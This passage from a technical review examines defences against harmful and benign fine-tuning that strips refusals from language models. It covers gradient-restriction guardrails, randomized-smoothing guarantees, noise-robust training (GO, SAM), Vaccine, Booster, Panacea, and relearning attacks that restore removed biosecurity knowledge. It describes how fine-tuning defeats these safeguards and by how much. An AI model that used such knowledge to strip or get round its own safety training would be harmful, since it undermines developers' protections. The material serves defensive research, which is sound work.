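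Some defences nevertheless separate safety from usefulness. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, record each layer's inputs while the model processes a set of harmful prompts. They allow only weight changes that leave the layer's outputs for those inputs unchanged. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on maths problems this way, its harmful score was 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for AsFT, the penalty method of Yang and colleagues. Its maths accuracy was also slightly higher, at 28.0% versus 26.0%.

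Springer and colleagues cite this method as an example of a defence that protects only the starting point, because the training path will later bend around that protection. That criticism seems too strong. If no layer's output changes for the recorded prompts, the next layer's inputs don't change, and the model's replies to those prompts stay the same however long training lasts. The protection can still fail on prompts unlike the recorded ones, or if the restriction is only approximate. *ASCENT* (2026) does more to allow for sensitive directions that change, by recalculating the protected directions during training.

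### A broken route to refusal

Guo and colleagues explain the damage from benign fine-tuning differently. In their view, a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining, and safety training teaches it to connect those representations to refusal. They propose that benign fine-tuning leaves the representations in place but disrupts the connection near the model's output.

Refusals are easy to recover after benign fine-tuning. When a model had been fine-tuned on 100 benign examples, training it on ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. In one version of Llama, starting the reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. As with harmful fine-tuning, the model seems to have kept most of what it needs to refuse.

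To find the damage, Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher matrix for refusals, one block of weights at a time. Before any extra safety training, the largest eigenvalue in each block averaged 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for science questions, which supports the low-rank premise. Extra safety training then made the largest eigenvalues about 100 times smaller in most layers. Benign fine-tuning shrank them further in the middle layers, but in the last layer the largest eigenvalue of one weight matrix grew 11.2-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for science questions.

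If this is right, the curvature λ starts out small, and the aligned checkpoint isn't in a sharp valley. With a curvature 100 times lower, the model would have to drift ten times as far for the same damage. The curvature would also change during training, whereas the t⁴ law treats it as constant. If it rose, the damage would grow faster than t⁴, which fits the late collapse that Wang and colleagues saw.

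But the changes in curvature may partly result from changes in how confidently the model refuses. Guo and colleagues calculate curvature from gradients on fixed refusal texts, and these gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident of refusing. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 99.9% to 90%, the squared slope of its score grows 10,000-fold. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore have higher measured curvature, whatever made it stop. Similarly, curvature may have fallen after safety training partly because the model had already seen the test prompts, which came from the safety training set. But lower confidence in refusing wouldn't explain why the increase in curvature is confined to the last layers.

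Their most striking evidence for the last layer is also less informative than it looks. They copied the safety-trained model's activations after the final layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 96.9% of the gap between the scores of refusing and complying tokens. But after the final layer, the model only has to convert its activations into token scores, so copying them there would remove almost any difference between the two models. Lee and colleagues restored refusals in harmfully fine-tuned models by copying activations at a much earlier layer.

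Guo and colleagues also question whether conflict between the gradients of benign data and safety is the main cause of the damage. They used two existing methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and trained three versions of Llama on them:

| Version of Llama | 100 random examples | Least conflict, first method | Least conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
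| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Even the least conflicting examples broke safety in more than half of the tests. Springer and colleagues would predict this if a small initial overlap doesn't protect the model for long. But the first method reduced attack success by 9 to 29 points, so the damage was not similar. The Alpaca examples with the least conflict may also still conflict somewhat with safety, because all of them show an assistant following instructions.

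## What robustness to random noise guarantees, and whether training for it helps

Chen and colleagues prove that a model's tolerance of random noise limits the damage that any weight change of a given size can do, including one from harmful fine-tuning. They conclude that enlarging a model's basin should make it harder to corrupt. But the limit applies to a noisy version of the model and covers only weight changes much smaller than those real fine-tuning makes, so only experiments can show whether training a model to tolerate noise also protects its refusals.

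### How averaging over noise limits change

The proof uses randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers developed to protect image classifiers. Let A(θ) be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The smoothed score Ā(θ) is the average of A over many copies of the model, each with its own Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight. If the aligned model's smoothed score is p, and fine-tuning moves the weights from θ₀ to θ₁, then

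Ā(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into x. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

The bound comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud of points in weight space, centred on the model. Fine-tuning moves the centre, which changes the cloud's density at each point but not the score there. If the old and new clouds mostly overlap, their average scores must be similar, even if the score changes abruptly from one point to the next.

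The score falls fastest if all the unsafe points lie beyond a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards it. When 90% of the copies are on the safe side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. After the centre has moved t units, the share still on the safe side is Φ(1.28 − t/σ), which equals the bound. Since this worst case is possible, a tighter bound requires knowing more about the model than p and σ.

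The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula because only the noise along the direction of movement matters, and its standard deviation is σ however many weights there are. This is why the guarantee covers such short distances. With σ = 0.003, a noisy copy of a 7-billion-weight model is about 251 units from the original. Yet if two models are only 0.071 units apart, the distributions of their noisy copies overlap by less than one part in 10³¹.

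### The fine-tuned model itself isn't covered

Both scores in the bound are averages over noisy models, so the guarantee helps only if someone adds noise to the fine-tuned weights before using them. The fine-tuned checkpoint itself could answer every harmful request even if nearly all of its noisy copies refused, because a single setting of the weights contributes nothing to the average.

Chen and colleagues suggest using one noisy copy of the model instead of averaging over many, citing a theorem that a single copy's score will be close to the average. But the theorem assumes that the score changes at a limited rate as the weights change, so it doesn't apply to the refusal rate, which changes in jumps.

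A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could add noise to the weights, although an attacker with a private copy has no reason to. In *Panacea*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, to a model they had fine-tuned on data containing 10% harmful examples. Stronger noise made harmful replies rarer, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the task it had just learned, to 0.7% at the highest strength. A classifier judged whether the replies were harmful, so some of the apparent improvement may come from replies that no longer made sense.

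### How far the guarantee reaches

For Qwen2.5-7B, p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. These values give the following guarantees:

| Distance from the aligned checkpoint | Guaranteed average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.002 | 73% |
| 0.0038 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.071 | less than 1 in 10¹¹⁰ |

The last row is the shortest fine-tuning distance that Chen and colleagues list. It is about 18 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to one half, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing about any of their fine-tuned models.

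The paper also lists a "guaranteed region" of 0.01 for this model. At that distance, the bound guarantees only that noisy copies refuse 2% of harmful requests on average. A region of 0.01 makes more sense with one of the stronger noise levels that appear elsewhere in the paper. The guarantee at that distance would then be 61% for σ = 0.01 and 83% for σ = 0.03. But in the paper's measurements of random noise, Qwen2.5-7B no longer works at those levels. Even with σ = 0.03, the guarantee at a distance of 0.071 would be only 14%.

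A higher refusal rate barely extends the range. If noisy copies refused all but one request in a million, the guarantee would still fall to one half at 0.014 units. Such a high rate would also be hard to establish. If all of 100,000 random tests ended in a refusal, the 99% confidence bound on p would keep the guarantee at or above one half only out to about 0.012 units.

Widening the basin extends the guarantee in proportion to σ, but the basin would have to become much wider. Noisy copies would need to refuse 90% of requests at σ = 0.055 to guarantee a refusal rate of one half at a distance of 0.071 units. That σ is about nine times the level at which Qwen2.5-7B's coding score reaches zero. For an update of 3 units, like the harmful one to Llama-3.1-8B, σ would have to be about 2.3, far larger than a typical weight. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 tolerates nearly twice as much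 noise per weight as the 7-billion one, which would extend the guarantee of one half from about 0.004 to 0.008 units.

Chen and colleagues expect the gap to close as models grow, because the basin gets wider while the distance needed to learn a new task gets shorter. In large enough models, all fine-tuning might stay within the guaranteed region. They acknowledge that fine-tuning can still leave this region in current models, which therefore need other protection. If the new task is to comply with harmful requests, though, a model can't both learn it and keep its refusals. As the basin widened, the bound would therefore require harmful fine-tuning to move the weights further, even as other tasks needed less movement.

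### If a few noisy models are unsafe

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give a result in the other direction in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, where they use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to study noisy images. The theorem holds for any set of points in any number of dimensions, so we can also apply it to weights.

Suppose that a share μ of noisy models is unsafe, where μ is less than one half. The median distance from a noisy model to the nearest unsafe one is then at most

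−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

and it equals this value if the unsafe models fill everything beyond a flat boundary. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero. With σ = 0.003, the limits are:

| Share of noisy models that are unsafe | Median distance to an unsafe model, at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0070 |
| 0.1% | 0.0093 |
| One in a million | 0.0143 |

If only 1% of noisy models are unsafe, at least half of all noisy models are within 0.007 units of an unsafe one. By comparison, noisy models are 251 units from the aligned checkpoint. The typical noisy model can be more than 0.071 units from an unsafe one only if fewer than one in 10¹²³ noisy models is unsafe, and no sampling test could establish a rate that low.

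However, the theorem doesn't give the distance from the aligned checkpoint, θ₀, to the nearest unsafe model. Suppose every model more than 251.005 units from θ₀ is unsafe and every closer one is safe. Then about 1% of noisy models would be unsafe. The typical noisy model would be only 0.005 units from an unsafe one, but θ₀ would be about 251 units away. A high failure rate under noise therefore doesn't prove that the aligned checkpoint is close to an unsafe model.

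If the boundary is flat, the same formula does give its distance from the starting point. Ford and colleagues found that image classifiers come fairly close to this prediction. In one example, they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photo of a panda, and a classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error 0.246 units from the photo, and a directed search found one at 0.189. The search also found an error with a different label only 0.024 units away. Noise tests can therefore estimate the distance to one kind of error reasonably well and miss a much closer error of another kind.

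They also compared training classifiers on images with random noise to training them on images with small directed changes, chosen to cause errors. Both methods made classifiers more robust to both kinds of change, but training on noise improved noise tolerance more, while training on directed changes increased the distance to the nearest error more. If weights behave like images in this respect, training against random noise is an indirect way to protect a model from harmful fine-tuning.

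### Training against random weight noise

To enlarge the basin, Chen and colleagues propose a training method called GO, short for Gaussian-augmented optimizer. It adds noise to the weights, calculates the gradient there, and then uses this gradient to update the original weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

The average damage from noise depends on total curvature, so GO mainly moves the model towards weights where that curvature is low. It does not directly reduce the slope, because uphill and downhill moves cancel out on average. Harmful fine-tuning follows a slope, so a model could become much more tolerant of noise and still be easy to corrupt.

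They used GO to pretrain a small model with 127 million weights on web text for 300,000 steps with σ = 0.01, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca with an ordinary optimiser. Fine-tuning raised its loss on the original web text from 2.97 to 3.37, while the loss of a model pretrained with AdamW rose from 2.94 to 3.49. The GO model forgot less and learned the new instructions almost as quickly.

That is a good result for benign fine-tuning, but it may not carry over to harmful fine-tuning. A model can learn to follow instructions and still predict web text well, but learning to comply with harmful requests means no longer refusing them. A model that learns new tasks as easily as before may therefore lose its refusals just as easily. Chen and colleagues didn't test GO on refusals or harmful fine-tuning, and their small model had no safety training.

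They did compare GO with a method that uses directed changes. In sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, each training step first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ + ρ ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖)

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM to improve models' performance on new data, not their safety. For a small ρ, the loss after the uphill move is about L + ρ‖∇L‖, so SAM penalises steep slopes, which have little effect on GO. Each SAM step requires two gradient calculations, which doubles the computation.

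The comparison used shorter pretraining runs of 40,000 steps. The table lists the models' losses on the original web text under strong random noise and after fine-tuning on C4, another collection of web text. The distances are calculated from the paper's units and the model's size.

| Pretraining method | Undisturbed | Noise, 394 units | C4, 0.6 units | C4, 2.3 units | C4, 3.9 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
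| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 3.51 | 7.13 | 8.53 |
| SAM, ρ = 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 3.10 | 4.47 | 8.26 |
| GO, σ = 0.01 | 3.11 | 3.52 | 3.15 | 4.55 | 6.69 |

GO is much better than SAM under strong noise, but SAM is slightly better after short fine-tuning updates. This also holds for fine-tuning on maths and code, where GO is better only at longer distances. The short distances are probably more relevant, because even the longer Alpaca run on Qwen2.5-7B moved the weights less, relative to the size of the model, than the shortest C4 update in the table.

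Chen and colleagues nevertheless argue that the damage from random noise is an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning, since benign training is meant to improve the model. Their figures contradict this for weight changes of equal length. For the AdamW model, fine-tuning on C4 that moved the weights by 0.6 units raised the loss by 0.46, while noise about 100 times as long raised it by 0.02. The limit doesn't hold for refusals either. In tests by Guo and colleagues, ordinary Alpaca training removed far more of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusals than random noise does, though the noise tests used different requests.

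Models that tolerate more noise don't reliably forget less either. GO and SAM with ρ = 1 improved both measures on C4, maths and code. Chen and colleagues also tested continuous dropout, which multiplies activations by random noise during training. At one setting, the model's loss under the strongest noise was 4.97, compared with 7.41 for the AdamW model, but after the longest fine-tuning updates it had forgotten more than the AdamW model on all three datasets. On C4, its loss reached 10.42, compared with 8.53 for the AdamW model.

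### Refining an aligned model with random steps

Liu and colleagues apply a related idea to safety itself. They first give a model 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a few steps of zeroth-order refinement, which needs no backpropagation. Each step draws a random direction v and compares the safety loss at two points on opposite sides of the current weights:

θ ← θ − η · [L(θ + βv) − L(θ − βv)]/(2β) · v

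This is close to an evolution strategy with a single pair of noisy copies, and on average it follows the gradient of the noise-averaged loss. Liu and colleagues prove that if ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, one small enough step reduces the expected gap between the noisy loss and the ordinary loss. The theorem covers only the average effect of random noise, so it doesn't guarantee protection against a worst-case direction.

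For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the refinement did little against weight noise. When they refined all the layers, attack success under their strongest weight noise stayed exactly the same on all three measures. They then refined only the layers that seemed most sensitive to noise and quantization:

| Disturbance and measure | After safety training | After refining selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise, HarmBench classifier | 12.0% | 10.7% |
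| Weight noise, Llama Guard 3 | 10.7% | 9.7% |
| Weight noise, refusal phrases | 14.7% | 15.6% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, HarmBench classifier | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, Llama Guard 3 | 25.0% | 17.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations, refusal phrases | 31.7% | 27.3% |

The changes under weight noise are only a few requests in size, and one of them is for the worse. The ordinary safety training had a much larger effect, roughly halving the Llama Guard rate under the same noise.

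Oddly, a method based on random weight changes helps more against quantization than against random weight changes. This is possibly because a single random direction in 8 billion dimensions contains very little of the gradient, so a few steps can barely reshape the loss, while even tiny weight changes can alter which values the weights round to. Comparing the method with random weight changes of the same size, made without feedback from the loss, would show whether this is the cause.

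In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ten refinement steps reduced average attack success more than ten extra steps of ordinary safety training did, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. The refinement takes about two and a half minutes and a third of the memory of ordinary training. Their main experiments cover noise and quantization but not fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the refined model is any harder to corrupt through fine-tuning.

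### Random and directed changes in the same defence

The most direct comparison under an attack comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose dangerous knowledge rather than refuse to share it. Like safety training, unlearning can be undone by brief fine-tuning, in this case on a little of the removed material. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared several versions of one unlearning method. One version minimised the unlearning loss averaged over random weight noise, as GO does. Another used SAM to minimise the loss after a small weight change in the direction that most undid the unlearning.

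They tested the versions on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, using multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. The figures are the share of questions the model got wrong, so a higher figure means less of the knowledge had come back. Guessing would get about 75% wrong.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | 20 examples, one pass | 20 examples, three passes | 60 examples, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
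| Ordinary unlearning | 74% | 57% | 37% | 37% |
| With random noise | 74% | 65% | 42% | 41% |
| With SAM | 74% | 70% | 59% | 45% |

Both changes helped, but SAM helped more than random noise. Its advantage was largest when the attacker repeated the same 20 examples, where random noise did little better than ordinary unlearning. With 40 examples, SAM and random noise tied at 50%. Every version was less resistant when the attacker used more examples, and 60 examples restored much of the knowledge even after training with SAM.

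Some of the benefit may come from smoother training in general. Fan and colleagues also tried averaging the weights from different points in training, without simulating any weight changes. The resulting model got 69% wrong after one pass through 20 examples, almost as good as SAM and better than random noise. After three passes it got only 43% wrong, so SAM's advantage seems to be that it withstands longer attacks.

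The simulated move in SAM was only 0.01 units long. A move of 0.001 gave little protection, while a move of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. Developers therefore can't simply simulate an update as long as the one a real attack makes.

After fine-tuning on news, maths or film reviews, which are unrelated to biosecurity, the SAM version had also recovered less of the dangerous knowledge than the ordinary one. That test didn't include the version trained with random noise. Both the SAM and random-noise versions held up fully against prompts designed to draw out the removed knowledge, whereas ordinary unlearning became much less effective. So training against random noise can improve robustness to prompts while adding little protection against repeated fine-tuning.

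### Simulating harmful fine-tuning during safety training

Other defences use directed changes to protect refusals. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, found that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations. During safety training, they therefore shift the activations on purpose and train the model to respond safely anyway. If hₗ is the activation at layer l and gₗ is the gradient of the safety loss with respect to it, the shift is

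hₗ ← hₗ + ρ gₗ/‖gₗ‖

Like SAM, Vaccine uses directed perturbations, but it applies them to activations rather than weights. It also needs more compute and memory than ordinary safety training. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explains that each step requires two passes through the model and that Vaccine must store gradients and perturbations for every layer.

Booster, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, is closer to the attack itself. It simulates a short harmful step in weight space and penalises how much that step reduces the loss on harmful examples. If g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and g_h is the gradient of the harmful loss, training follows

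g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g̃_h is the harmful gradient after a simulated step of length ε. Such a step lowers the harmful loss by about ε‖g_h‖, so Booster tries to flatten the very slope that harmful fine-tuning follows.

But this slope is hard to flatten, because the harmful loss is very sensitive to the score of a compliant opening token when the model is very likely to refuse. To flatten the loss without making compliance more likely, Booster has to make that score less sensitive to the weights. Booster also flattens the slope only near the aligned checkpoint, and the slope can become steeper once fine-tuning has moved the model away.

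Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combined the two methods. At each step, their hybrid calculates g_s with Vaccine's shifted activations and adds Booster's penalty. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training with each defence and then fine-tuned it once through 500 harmful examples:

| Defence | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moderation score after (lower is safer) |
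|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |
| Hybrid | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |

None of the defences preserved more than half of the refusals. OpenAI's moderation system rated the hybrid's replies safest, but the hybrid refused the fewest requests. Akram and colleagues suggest that shifting activations makes the content of replies less harmful, while Booster's penalty preserves the model's tendency to refuse.

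The evidence for such a trade-off is weak because the experiment used only ten requests. The difference between 50% and 20% is three requests, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. A second hybrid trained with identical settings refused 40% of requests instead of 20%. The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison, so it can't show how much any of the defences helped.

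### How the defences held up in later tests

Wang and colleagues provide the missing baseline in *Panacea*, with a larger test of 1,000 harmful requests. They gave versions of Llama-2-7B safety training with and without the defences, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, mostly maths problems, for 20 passes. The figures are the share of requests that drew a harmful reply:

| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | No defence | Vaccine | Booster |
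|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 27.5% | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 45.8% | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| 15% | 56.2% | 40.3% | 60.7% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

Vaccine roughly halved the harm when up to 10% of the data was harmful. As the harmful share grew, Vaccine's advantage shrank, and Booster went from helping a little to doing slightly worse than no defence. Only the first row covers benign fine-tuning. All the models remained fairly safe there, so good results on benign data are weak evidence of how well a defence resists an attack.

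Vaccine's protection also depended on the task and the test. When the 10% of harmful examples were mixed with sentences to classify as positive or negative, the harmful rate was 53.8% with Vaccine and 55.5% without it. When they were mixed with general instructions, the rate was 34.7% with Vaccine and 23.1% without it. After fine-tuning on the maths mixture, the Vaccine model gave harmful replies to 49.6% of AdvBench requests, and the undefended model to 17.7%. But Vaccine helped when the harmful examples came from a different collection, lowering the AdvBench rate from 84.8% to 73.7%.

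Wang and colleagues also found that, during fine-tuning, the loss on harmful examples fell more slowly with Vaccine than without a defence. But it kept falling, and the model became more harmful as training went on, so Vaccine seems to delay the damage rather than prevent it. The researchers used these tests to argue for a rival method, but one of them also created Vaccine and Booster, so an unfair comparison is less likely.

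Their own method, also called Panacea, accepts that fine-tuning will damage the model and tries to reverse the damage afterwards. During fine-tuning, the company running the training uses a set of harmful examples to calculate the direction that most increases the harmful loss. It then moves the finished model a fixed distance ρ that way:

θ ← θ + ρ ∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖

where h is the loss on the harmful examples. With 10% harmful data, this final move cut the harmful rate of Llama-2-7B from 44.3% to 20.1%, while its maths accuracy went from 16.0% to 16.7%. Random noise had also reduced harmful replies, but at a much higher cost to accuracy.

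Directed changes therefore also work better than random ones for repairing a model. But the repair was only partial. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, the repaired model still gave harmful replies to 34.8% of requests.
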